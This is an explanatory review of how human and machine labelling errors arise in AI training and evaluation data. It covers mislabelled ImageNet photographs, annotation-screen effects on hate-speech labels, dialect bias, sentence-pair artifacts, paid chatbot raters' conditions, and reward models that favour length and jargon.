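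Wrong labels also collect in newer tests. When models do well on a test, developers often build a harder one from the items that models still get wrong, but a wrong label can also make a correct answer count as an error. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) examined the ImageNet photographs that 66 models all got wrong. Using the labels from Volkov and colleagues, he counted 61% of these as mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. In ImageNet-Hard, a published test built this way, 32% of the photographs taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. Guo recommends that developers first test their selection method on relabelled photographs, and that they publish corrected answers for existing tests.

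Similar checks now extend beyond images. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) describes asking a GPT model to judge questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, that two other models both got wrong. But a second opinion, from a model or a person, can be wrong. Guo found that the two full relabellings of ImageNet's validation set, from 2020 and 2026, agree on only 86% of the photographs about whether the original label is right.

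## Text written and labelled by crowdworkers

ImageNet's creators showed their workers one category at a time, and nobody can now tell exactly which labels a different screen would have produced. For text, researchers have tested how the screen affects labels by randomly assigning people to different versions. In late 2022, Kern, Eckman and colleagues asked 917 US crowdworkers to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language (*Annotation Sensitivity*, 2023). All the workers read the same definitions and examples, and they earned a fixed hourly wage, so they had no financial reason to prefer one answer to another.

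### The same tweets on five screens

Each worker used one of five versions of the screen and labelled up to 50 tweets. In every version, three workers labelled each tweet. Kern and colleagues trained a separate model on the labels from each version. The table gives the share of labels that were positive and the models' scores on a test that combined labels from all five versions.

| Version of the screen | Offensive | Hate speech | Model score, offensive | Model score, hate speech |
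|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions together | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

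Changing the screen could raise the number of hate speech labels by a quarter, from 26.8% to 33.5%. Workers who saw both questions together labelled the least hate speech and the least offensive language. Kern and colleagues suspect this design is the most common because it needs the fewest clicks. Some workers may have ticked one box and moved on without considering the other. That would explain the missing offensive-language labels better than the missing hate speech labels, because hate speech was the first box. Seeing the two categories together may instead have made workers distinguish them more sharply. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Kern and colleagues regret not including a version with the boxes reversed.

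The study also can't show which screen produced the best labels, because the researchers had no independent measure of hate speech and doubt that a single correct answer exists for many tweets. Survey researchers have long known that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" something or "allow" it, especially on matters of opinion.

### How much of the difference reached the models

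The models were copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Kern and colleagues trained them on 2,250 of the tweets and tested them on the other 750. The scores in the table are balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on positive and negative labels, so guessing scores 50%. The models' scores differ by only about three points for offensive language and two for hate speech.

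None of the comparisons showed a model scoring best on test labels from the same screen as its training labels, as it should have if it had learned labelling habits specific to that screen. But the models disagreed about individual tweets. On offensive language, the model trained on the single-screen labels agreed with the other four at 0.68 to 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The other four agreed with each other at 0.86 or higher.

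The screen therefore seems to have affected which tweets a model would flag, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Kern and colleagues trained each model ten times to account for random variation in training, but they collected each set of labels only once. Two groups of workers would have produced somewhat different labels even with identical screens, and the experiment doesn't show how much the resulting models would have differed.

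The models agreed with each other more than the labels did. For hate speech, agreement between the majority labels from any two screens ranged from 0.48 to 0.60, while agreement between the models trained on them ranged from 0.75 to 0.84. One would expect this if much of the disagreement in the labels was random, because training averages over many tweets.

### Order and fatigue

The order of the questions also affected the labels. In an earlier experiment by Beck and others, which Kern and colleagues cite, workers labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The share they labelled offensive hardly changed. In the 2022 experiment, workers who judged offensive language on a second pass through the tweets found less of it (54.4%) than those who judged it on the first pass (59.0%).

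Fatigue is a plausible cause. Workers on a second pass have already answered up to 50 questions, and they may stop looking for problems if they are tired or bored. Kern and colleagues had not tested this directly. Workers might instead feel they have made their point once they have called a tweet hateful.

Earlier items can also change how people judge later ones. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed giving lower subjectivity scores after reading several highly subjective texts in a row. This is one person's impression, but the paper cites similar effects in ratings of emotion, product reviews and hate speech, the last from a 2024 study by Beck and colleagues. Each Estonian annotator had received the texts in a separately shuffled order. Shuffling doesn't stop earlier texts from influencing people, but different people are influenced by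 different texts, so more of the error is random.

### Correcting a machine's suggestions

To save time, developers often have a model fill in the labels and ask people to correct them. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how well people do this. They showed 2,784 crowdworkers ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions presented as an AI's suggestion. The researchers had written these figures themselves and deliberately made some of them wrong. Experts had already established the right answers, so this experiment, unlike the tweet experiment, could measure accuracy.

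Half of the workers only had to mark each suggestion as right or wrong. The other half also had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This second group accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones. Its accuracy was slightly higher, 68% against 66%, but there was no difference once the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics. Discouraging corrections in this way would do more harm if nearly all the suggestions were wrong.

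Workers with a more favourable view of AI also missed more errors. The researchers had measured these attitudes a week earlier, but only for the 1,230 workers who had completed a survey. They could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about these workers might explain the missed errors. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong made no clear difference to how people treated the rest.

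The kind of error mattered much more. Workers caught 82% of mistyped numbers, but only 31% of errors they could recognise only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. At that rate, a majority vote would catch even fewer. If five people independently checked such an error, at least three would catch it only about 18% of the time. Otherwise, the machine's mistake would stay in the dataset with the majority's approval. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between annotators can overstate quality when everyone has seen the same suggestion, and cite earlier research finding that correcting a machine's labels leaves more systematic errors than labelling from scratch.

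### Tweets in African American English

In other cases, annotators may lack the knowledge to understand the text. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied labels for tweets in African American English, a group of dialects spoken by many Black Americans and some other people. Words that are friendly or neutral in these dialects can look abusive to outsiders. In 2019 Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's sister company Jigsaw, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although the two can mean the same thing.

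Sap and colleagues examined two widely used datasets, one of about 25,000 tweets, which also supplied the tweets for the screen experiment, and one of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a program that had learned how word use differed between areas with different racial make-ups. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely crowdworkers were to label it offensive in the smaller dataset (a correlation of 0.42) and abusive in the larger one (0.35).

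These correlations don't show that the workers were wrong. The smaller dataset's creators found its tweets by searching for terms from a database of hate speech, which may have turned up many dialect tweets containing slurs and few ordinary ones. The classifiers that Sap and colleagues trained on the labels provide stronger evidence of a problem. The classifier trained on the smaller dataset flagged as offensive 46.3% of the dialect tweets that crowdworkers had judged inoffensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in English more typical of White users. The classifier trained on the larger dataset wrongly flagged 26.0% and 4.5% respectively as abusive.

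So the classifiers were harsher on the dialect than the people whose labels they had learned from. This can happen when a dialect and a label usually occur together. Suppose workers label 900 out of 1,000 dialect tweets as offensive. A model can then score well by treating the dialect itself as a sign of offensiveness. If it flags all 900, along with 46 of the 100 harmless ones, it still matches the workers' labels about 95% of the time. The actual classifier was more accurate on dialect tweets than on the others, 94.3% against 87.5%, so a developer who checked only accuracy for each group might have concluded that it worked better for the dialect's speakers.

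The bias also appeared on tweets from outside the datasets. The classifier trained on the smaller dataset gave dialect tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, against 18.5% for the comparison group. When Sap and colleagues used tweets by people who had stated their race, the averages were 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for White authors. Nobody had labelled these tweets for offensiveness, so calling the gap a bias assumes that the two groups' tweets are about equally offensive on average. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) also found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on five sets of Twitter data.

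### What changed when annotators knew the dialect

To test whether workers were misreading the tweets, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 1,351 tweets. One group of workers saw only the text, a second also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. Five workers in each group judged each tweet. The table shows the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English; workers could also answer "maybe".

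| What workers knew | Could offend anyone | Offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced workers' ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only the reminder about race clearly reduced how offended the workers themselves were. The simplest explanation is that workers had misread some tweets and corrected their answers once they knew how the author was using the words. But the workers, three-quarters of whom were White, also learned from the extra instructions that race was relevant, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

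The choice between the two questions made more difference than the information about dialect. Workers who saw only the text said yes to "could this offend anyone?" far more often than to "does this offend you?" Labelling both answers "offensive" in a dataset mixes predictions about other people with personal reactions.

### Disagreement that more information won't resolve

People who understand a post can still disagree about whether it is offensive. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their own beliefs. Another 173 people rated parts of a larger set of 571 posts. Ratings differed most for posts expressing prejudice against Black people. In the first study, raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. People who worried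 more about the harm of hate speech rated them as more racist.

Neither more information about the author's dialect nor a majority vote would settle these differences, since the vote would mainly reflect whom the researchers had recruited. Whether raters who see little racism in such posts are wrong depends on whether the labels are meant to record how the people targeted would take a post or what the public thinks of it.

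People's beliefs had much less effect on how they rated posts in African American English. Conservative raters tended to find these posts more racist, but this was clear only in the larger set of posts. The researchers expected Black and White raters to differ in how offensive they found the dialect, but there was no significant difference. The first study used only five such posts, none with swear words, and about 13% of its participants were Black, so it could have missed a modest difference. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that recruiting more Black annotators would by itself correct the labels.

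Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with Perspective's scores. For the prejudiced posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. The difference was just short of statistical significance, and the researchers call this part of the work a pilot study. The result weakly suggests that the detector reflected some people's views more than others', but doesn't show why.

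Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to separate the sources of disagreement. In its basic form, their model treats each label as a sum:

label = true answer + difficulty of the item + annotator's lasting tendency + passing lapse

If the same person labelled an item again, a lapse such as a moment of distraction would probably not recur, but a lasting tendency would. Adding annotators averages out lapses, but it doesn't correct the labels on an item that misleads everyone, as a tweet might if it were in a dialect none of them knew.

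In a second form of the model, the true answer can differ from person to person, which suits questions such as whether a joke is offensive. Chew and colleagues provide a test of which form fits a dataset better. They tried the approach on pairs of sentences whose logical relation several annotators had judged, and found evidence of every component of the model. Researchers can use the model to find that a person consistently rates dialect tweets as more offensive, but not to decide whether to count this as an error or an opinion.

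### Pay and instructions

The evidence that higher pay makes annotators more careful is mixed. In 2009 Mason and Watts reported that Mechanical Turk workers who were paid more completed more tasks, but not more accurately. The way they were paid mattered more, and workers paid for finishing a set quota did better work than those paid for each piece. In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues offered half of the workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, and it made no clear difference. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win. Or the workers may already have been doing their best, and made mistakes because they did not know the rules for counting emissions.

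In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2024), Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen tested pay and instructions together, using photographs instead of text. They asked 307 crowdworkers to decide whether each of 100 building entrances was accessible to wheelchair users, and randomly gave them one of three sets of instructions. One group had clear rules, such as a maximum doorstep height of 2 cm and a requirement that ramps have a handrail. Another had the same rules without those details. The third had only a general standard, that a wheelchair user should be able to enter without another person's help. Half of each group could earn a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

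| | Accuracy | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules | 85.6% | 2.95 |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% | Similar to clear rules |
| General standard | 74.9% | 2.56 |
| With bonus, all instructions | 80.1% | 3.14 |
| Without bonus, all instructions | 78.2% | 2.47 |

Clear rules improved accuracy by almost 11 points, and the bonus improved it by about two. The bonus had a significant effect only among workers with clear rules, whose accuracy rose to 86.7% (87.5% in the paper's abstract). This makes sense, since extra effort helps most when people know what to look for.

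However, the test partly favoured clear rules, because one of the researchers had decided the correct answers by applying those same rules. Suppose ten of the photographs show a gentle ramp without a handrail. Workers given the general standard might reasonably decide that a wheelchair user could manage the ramp alone, and they would lose ten points, nearly the whole gap between the groups. The experiment shows that detailed rules make workers agree with whoever wrote them, which developers will want if they have a good definition. But detailed rules for offensive tweets could just as easily make every worker follow a definition that leads them to misread a dialect.

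The position paper *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025; also known as *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human*) argues that relying on pay can damage the data. Its main evidence comes from psychology. In a 1973 experiment, young children who liked drawing spent less time on it after researchers had promised them a reward and then stopped giving it. The rewarded children's drawings were also slightly worse. Santy and colleagues think something similar happens on crowdwork platforms. Payment and tiny, repetitive tasks reduce people's interest in the work, so they take shortcuts, such as having a chatbot do it. The platforms respond with more payments and tighter control, which reduces interest further.

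One paper recommends collecting data from activities that people enjoy, especially games. In the ESP Game, launched in 2004, players labelled pictures for fun and produced millions of labels. But few such games have lasted, and the paper names no machine-learning project that has kept one running.

The comparison with drawing is the weak point in this argument. Children like to draw, but few people would classify doorsteps for pleasure, so there may be little interest for payment to reduce. Laux and colleagues cite several reviews which agree that financial rewards improve performance on dull tasks but reach different conclusions about interesting ones. The argument may apply better to work that calls for some imagination, such as writing examples for a model to learn from.

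### Sentence pairs that gave away the answer

Crowdworkers wrote many of the examples that researchers used to test language understanding before chatbots became common. In two well-known datasets, SNLI from 2015 and MultiNLI from 2018, a worker read a sentence and wrote three new ones: one that had to be true if the first was, one that might be true and one that could not be true. The model's task was to classify each pair of original and new sentences by these three relations.

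In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair. It was right for 67.0% of the SNLI pairs, even though there should have been no way to know the answer without the first sentence. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, the classifier scored about 53%, against 35% for the most common answer.

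The classifier succeeded because workers had relied on a few easy patterns. For a sentence that could not be true, they often added a word such as "nobody" or "never". For a sentence that had to be true, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a sentence that might be true, they added a reason or purpose, such as that a woman selling bamboo sticks was doing so to provide for her family.

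Suppose "not" appears in 20 of every 100 sentences written to be false, and in 5 of every 100 sentences of each of the other two kinds. With 100 sentences of each kind, 20 of the 30 that contain "not" are false, so a model that labels all 30 "false" is right two-thirds of the time without using the first sentence.

Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers used these patterns to write quickly. Mechanical Turk usually pays by the task, which rewards speed, but the researchers did not test whether pay was the cause. SNLI's instructions probably also contributed. They gave the example of two dogs running through a field, from which it followed that there were "animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of a sentence that had to be true.

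The distortion was in which sentences people chose to write, and it was visible only across thousands of examples. It didn't make the labels wrong. A sentence containing "nobody" usually did contradict the first sentence, and an auditor checking the pairs one by one would have approved them.

It also made models look better than they were. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into those their simple classifier had got right and those it had got wrong. A leading model of the time scored 93.4% on the first set of SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the second. Some pairs in the second set may have been difficult for other reasons, but such a large gap suggests the model was using the same giveaways. Deleting the easy pairs might not have helped. If developers removed every false sentence containing "no", for example, the word would become a sign that a sentence was not false.

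The problem was common but not universal. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a test by Poliak and colleagues in which models that saw only the second sentence did better than always guessing the most common answer in six of ten datasets. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reported that when the researchers removed the first sentence from MultiNLI pairs, BERT and two newer models did no better than such guessing, while one older model still scored about 45%. The researchers took this as a sign that BERT and the two newer models did not exploit the giveaways. That conclusion is too strong, because these models had trained on complete pairs. A model may fail when half of its input is missing and still use the word "nobody" as a shortcut when it sees both sentences.

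### Models that learned individual writers

Writers also have personal habits, and a few people often write most of a dataset. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. One person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

Geva and colleagues gave BERT the identity of each example's writer. Its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. A gain of 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA, a much smaller dataset than MultiNLI, could have been chance. The writer's identity should be irrelevant to the answer, so a gain suggests that writers had habits that helped BERT predict the answers. BERT could also identify the most prolific writers in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA from their text alone, but it did this poorly for MultiNLI.

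The researchers then tested models on questions by people whose work was not in the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for each of five groups of less prolific writers than for a random selection of questions. Some of these groups had written only about 50 of the test questions, so the individual figures are imprecise. Results for the other two datasets were mixed.

Geva and colleagues tested whether some writers simply set harder questions. They took the most prolific writers one at a time and moved a small part of each person's questions into the training data. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in both question sets, whereas a few examples should have made little difference if the questions were simply hard. On MultiNLI, accuracy barely changed, perhaps because the dataset had 380 writers and about 400,000 examples, so no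 one person's style had much influence.

Testing on a randomly held-out part of the data would have hidden this problem, so Geva and colleagues recommend putting each writer's work entirely in either the training set or the test set.

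## Paid raters who compare chatbot answers

Chatbot raters mostly judge text that a model has written, so their habits show up in their choices, whereas crowdworkers who wrote sentence pairs left their habits in the text. Raters usually follow guidelines on matters such as accuracy, tone and relevance, and some score each answer instead of picking the better one. Judging answers takes far more reading than deciding whether a photograph contains a dog, and raters often work against a timer.

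### Pay, timers and checks

*The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that about 1,400 raters worked on Google's AI products in May 2025 through GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. Generalist raters started at $16 an hour, while "super raters", who usually had a master's degree or a doctorate, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work. Some workers came through staffing agencies and earned about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages because the agencies took a cut. GlobalLogic had laid off hundreds of people in the first months of the year.

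The Alphabet Workers Union (part of the Communications Workers of America) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025. The respondents included content moderators, search raters and writers as well as people who rate chatbots. According to the survey report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, they earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Most also spent time at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for it.

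About 69% of the respondents had to meet an average time for each task, and more than half of these said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A worker at Telus, another contractor, described having five minutes to check a video that could last three hours, with no pay for extra time. A former worker on the Outlier platform had five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some projects, a task expired after an hour and the worker earned nothing for it. Such rules give raters a reason to choose the answer that looks better rather than look up another fact, which takes time and may reduce their pay.

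Employers check the work. Telus includes quality-control tasks and grades its workers on them every week. But 86% of respondents said the standards they had to meet were somewhat or very unclear, and 31% had been suspended, usually without pay. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using guidelines that did not cover the range of answers that came up. The Outlier worker, who had expertise in business, said a reviewer without that expertise had marked them down, and that managers advised people to raise their average by doing more tasks instead of appealing. Checks like this measure agreement with the reviewer, so they improve accuracy only if the reviewer is right.

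The survey probably makes conditions look somewhat worse than they are. Its respondents volunteered through social media and workers' networks, and the union that ran it campaigns for better conditions. According to the report, 87% of respondents regularly get tasks they have not been adequately trained for, but that figure includes people who said it happened about once a month. About 46% said it happened several times a week or more.

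Conditions also vary between employers. *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling* (Bitter, 2026) reports that workers who trained AI for the two companies said they earned more per hour than in similar jobs they had held before. None of these reports compared ratings with correct answers, so they describe raters' working conditions but don't measure how often raters are wrong.

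### What Google says the ratings do

GlobalLogic's raters used to skip prompts that needed expertise they didn't have, such as coding or mathematics. Under new guidance in December 2024, they had to stop skipping these prompts, rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the expertise. One contractor asked whether the point of skipping had been to pass the task to someone better qualified, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which drew on reporting by TechCrunch.

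Google replied that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help, in aggregate, to measure how well its systems work. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) quotes its spokesperson, Shira McNamara, as adding that raters also give feedback on style and format. This is a reasonable defence of asking a non-expert to judge the layout of an answer about chemistry. Google's reply came before the 2025 reports, so it doesn't address what workers said in them about time limits and training. When Fraizer asked about conditions at GlobalLogic, Google said Hitachi was responsible for them.

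Ratings can affect a chatbot even if none becomes a training label. A developer might compare two versions of a model and release the one with the higher average rating. If raters overlook mistakes in confident prose, the more confident version may be released even if it makes more of them. Google's reply also covers only ratings. Ricardo Levario, a former super rater, told Fraizer that he often rewrote AI answers and drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products, which is a more direct way to influence a model.

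### Confident answers and missed mistakes

Measuring raters' errors requires someone to check the answers more carefully than the raters did. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo did this for crowdworkers hired through the online platform Prolific. One group of workers first scored 900 texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, while another group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models.

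A refusal to answer lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request lowered it much less. People probably often failed to notice these errors, since a false date is harder to spot than a refusal, though they may also not have minded them. Workers who were told to check a text for errors while scoring it gave scores that followed the errors more closely, so a developer's guidelines partly determine what an overall rating measures.

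In the second experiment, the researchers varied the tone of 1,500 answers from five models. They gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively, in simple or complex language, or gave no such instruction. They carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers found an error | Researchers found an error |
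|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers judged the assertive answers the most accurate, but the researchers found the most errors in them. The cautious answers were often shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The workers had been instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, not just to give an impression. Complex language made no significant difference to how many factual errors the workers reported.

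The researchers' percentages are rough because they rest on about 60 answers per style. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers and could easily be chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to blame on a small sample. Another limitation is that the researchers knew what they were testing.

Hosking and colleagues kept the most common answer for each text, which probably hid some errors as well. As with the emissions figures, such a vote discards an error that only one careful person noticed. But this would lower the crowdworkers' figures for every tone, so it cannot explain why they reported the fewest errors in the answers that had the most.

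Workers' overall impressions of an answer also affected how they rated its specific qualities. In some pairs, the researchers replaced one answer with an answer to a different prompt. Workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factually accurate, even though being off-topic doesn't make an answer less accurate. A rater who fills in separate boxes for accuracy, relevance and tone may therefore be recording one overall opinion several times.

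It is less clear whether this makes trained models more assertive. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality rose together, with a correlation of 0.68, but good answers may just sound more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality scores. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, because the models differed in many other ways. To show that the raters were responsible, researchers would need to train two copies of the same model, one on ordinary ratings and one on ratings by people who had checked the facts.

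### Lists, jargon and length

Raters' choices also vary with an answer's layout and vocabulary. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 examples from Skywork, a preference dataset used to train reward models. When only one of two answers was structured, for instance as a list, it was the preferred one 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one contained technical jargon. The paper treats all these choices as human, but Skywork combines several datasets, and some of its labels may have come from models.

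The 65.5% isn't enough to establish that people were biased towards lists, because lists suit some questions and an answer with a clear structure may also have better content. To separate these possibilities, Bharadwaj and colleagues made counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of an answer that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. For jargon, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to include more technical terms, then rewrite the result to remove them. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so any side effect of rewriting, such as smoother grammar, should be present in both.

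They did this for length, structure, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user, with 100 prompts for each. Three people judged every pair, and four reward models trained on the Skywork data scored the same pairs. People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, but the reward models gave it the higher score 60.1% of the time. People chose the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the reward models. The reward models favoured the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people did so about as often, so the 65.5% in the training data probably reflects a real liking for structure.

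Bharadwaj and colleagues summarised these results as correlations between having more of a feature and winning, on a scale from −1 if the answer with more of the feature always loses to +1 if it always wins. The average across the five features was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so the reward model favoured features that people, on average, slightly disliked. People liked structure, so they must have disliked some of the other features more than their average suggests.

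### How a model can learn a cue that people dislike

A reward model could learn to favour jargon even if raters don't. Suppose raters always choose the more informative of two answers, and that when only one answer contains jargon, that answer is the more informative one 54% of the time. A reward model that can't reliably recognise information can still predict the raters' choices slightly better than chance by favouring jargon. It then gives some credit for technical terms even when two answers differ only in vocabulary and people pick the plain one.

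This would mean that raters can make sensible choices and still produce a reward model with a bias they don't share. Someone who checked the ratings one by one would find nothing wrong, just as they would have found nothing wrong with the sentence pairs containing "nobody".

Imbalances in the training data plausibly explain the reward models' preference for jargon, but they explain the preference for length less well. People usually preferred the shorter version in the counterfactual pairs, and length had about the same relationship to people's choices in the training data. The reward models must have acquired their preference for long answers in some other way, perhaps from the language models they were built on. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train reward models on data without these imbalances, which would have shown how much each imbalance contributed.

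The human judgments are also uncertain. With 100 pairs for each feature, the percentages could be off by about ten points either way, and the judges often disagreed, most of all on length. Three of the researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions needed specialist knowledge, and they knew that vagueness was a suspected flaw. Sampling error alone can't explain the gaps of more than 26 points on length and jargon, and people outside the research team made those judgments.

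### AI evaluators and a correction

Developers also ask chatbots directly which of two answers is better, because this is cheaper than paying people. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet this way. The three models chose the version that agreed more with the user about 75–85% of the time, whereas people chose it about half the time. The models' choices on length and vagueness also differed widely from people's. Newer models may do better, but replacing hurried raters with an AI evaluator could introduce a larger systematic error than the one it removes.

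The researchers then tried to correct the reward models with extra training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had a particular feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. When jargon appears only in the losing answer, for example, the reward model learns to stop rewarding it. Between 500 and 1,000 of these new pairs were enough to change the models' scores. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

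| Feature | How often models favoured the version with more of it | How often models disagreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 | +3.8 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon, in the last column, are clearly larger than chance would produce. The correction may have made the models worse on structure. People like structured answers and the models already matched that preference, so training the models to penalise structure could only move them away from people's choices. The method penalises whatever feature a developer chooses, so the developer has to know beforehand whether people dislike it.

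The correction hardly changed the models' results on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, so it did no obvious damage elsewhere. But RewardBench only roughly predicts how a chatbot would behave after training with the corrected scores.

### Raters who contradict themselves

A single rater can also give the same material very different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such contradictions in two datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbots' answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

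The researchers looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. To find them, they used a program that represents the meaning of a prompt as a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more. They chose 15 because it was close to one standard deviation of the changes in a person's scores.

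| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs with scores at least 15 points apart | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Share of inconsistent pairs for the median rater | 56% | 37% |

These figures leave the true rate of inconsistency uncertain. In PRISM, the median rater was inconsistent on 56% of pairs, although only 20% of all pairs were inconsistent. That is possible if a few very consistent people rated many pairs. But the paper also gives an average difference of 23.7 points across all PRISM pairs. Since four-fifths of the pairs were less than 15 points apart, the inconsistent ones would have to differ by about 59 points on average to produce that figure. The PluriHarms figures don't match either. The paper gives 240 pairs that differed by more than 15 points, but its more detailed breakdown implies about 368.

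The most convincing cases come from PRISM, where some people scored an identical answer to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the two scores were at least 15 points apart, with an average difference of 35. One person gave the same chatbot reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West was a good role model.

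The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to people having no real opinion, which seems likely for the greeting. They thought 14 others, including the one about West, came from people forming an opinion on the spot, so the same answer could seem balanced one day and evasive the next. Because all 44 cases are failures, they don't show how often people gave the same answer the same score twice.

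### When similar prompts deserve different scores

The PluriHarms result is harder to interpret because nobody rated an identical prompt twice. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. A careful rater should give those prompts different scores, yet the test counts a gap of 15 points as inconsistent.

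The more detailed analysis took the expected direction into account but still had a version of this problem. The researchers called ratings "marginally inconsistent" if a person scored the more harmful prompt 16 to 30 points higher. This group included 65% of the observations on the four unequal pairs, but many of these raters may have been right. Scoring the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher is a better sign of error, and it happened in 8% of the observations.

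For the other three pairs, the researchers judged the two prompts to be equivalent. In about 29% of the observations on these pairs, the two scores differed by more than 15 points, and in 17% they differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. It is hard to think of a defensible view that would produce both scores, although the person may have thought the second request harmless because they didn't understand its technical terms.

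So some raters contradict themselves badly, but three pairs of prompts are too few to show how common this is, since the rate could depend heavily on how those prompts were worded. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own small survey with reworded prompts, and about 13% of people gave inconsistent scores.

### What filtering removes

The more inconsistent a rater in PluriHarms was, the lower their average harm score tended to be (a correlation of −0.65). This is why removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts.

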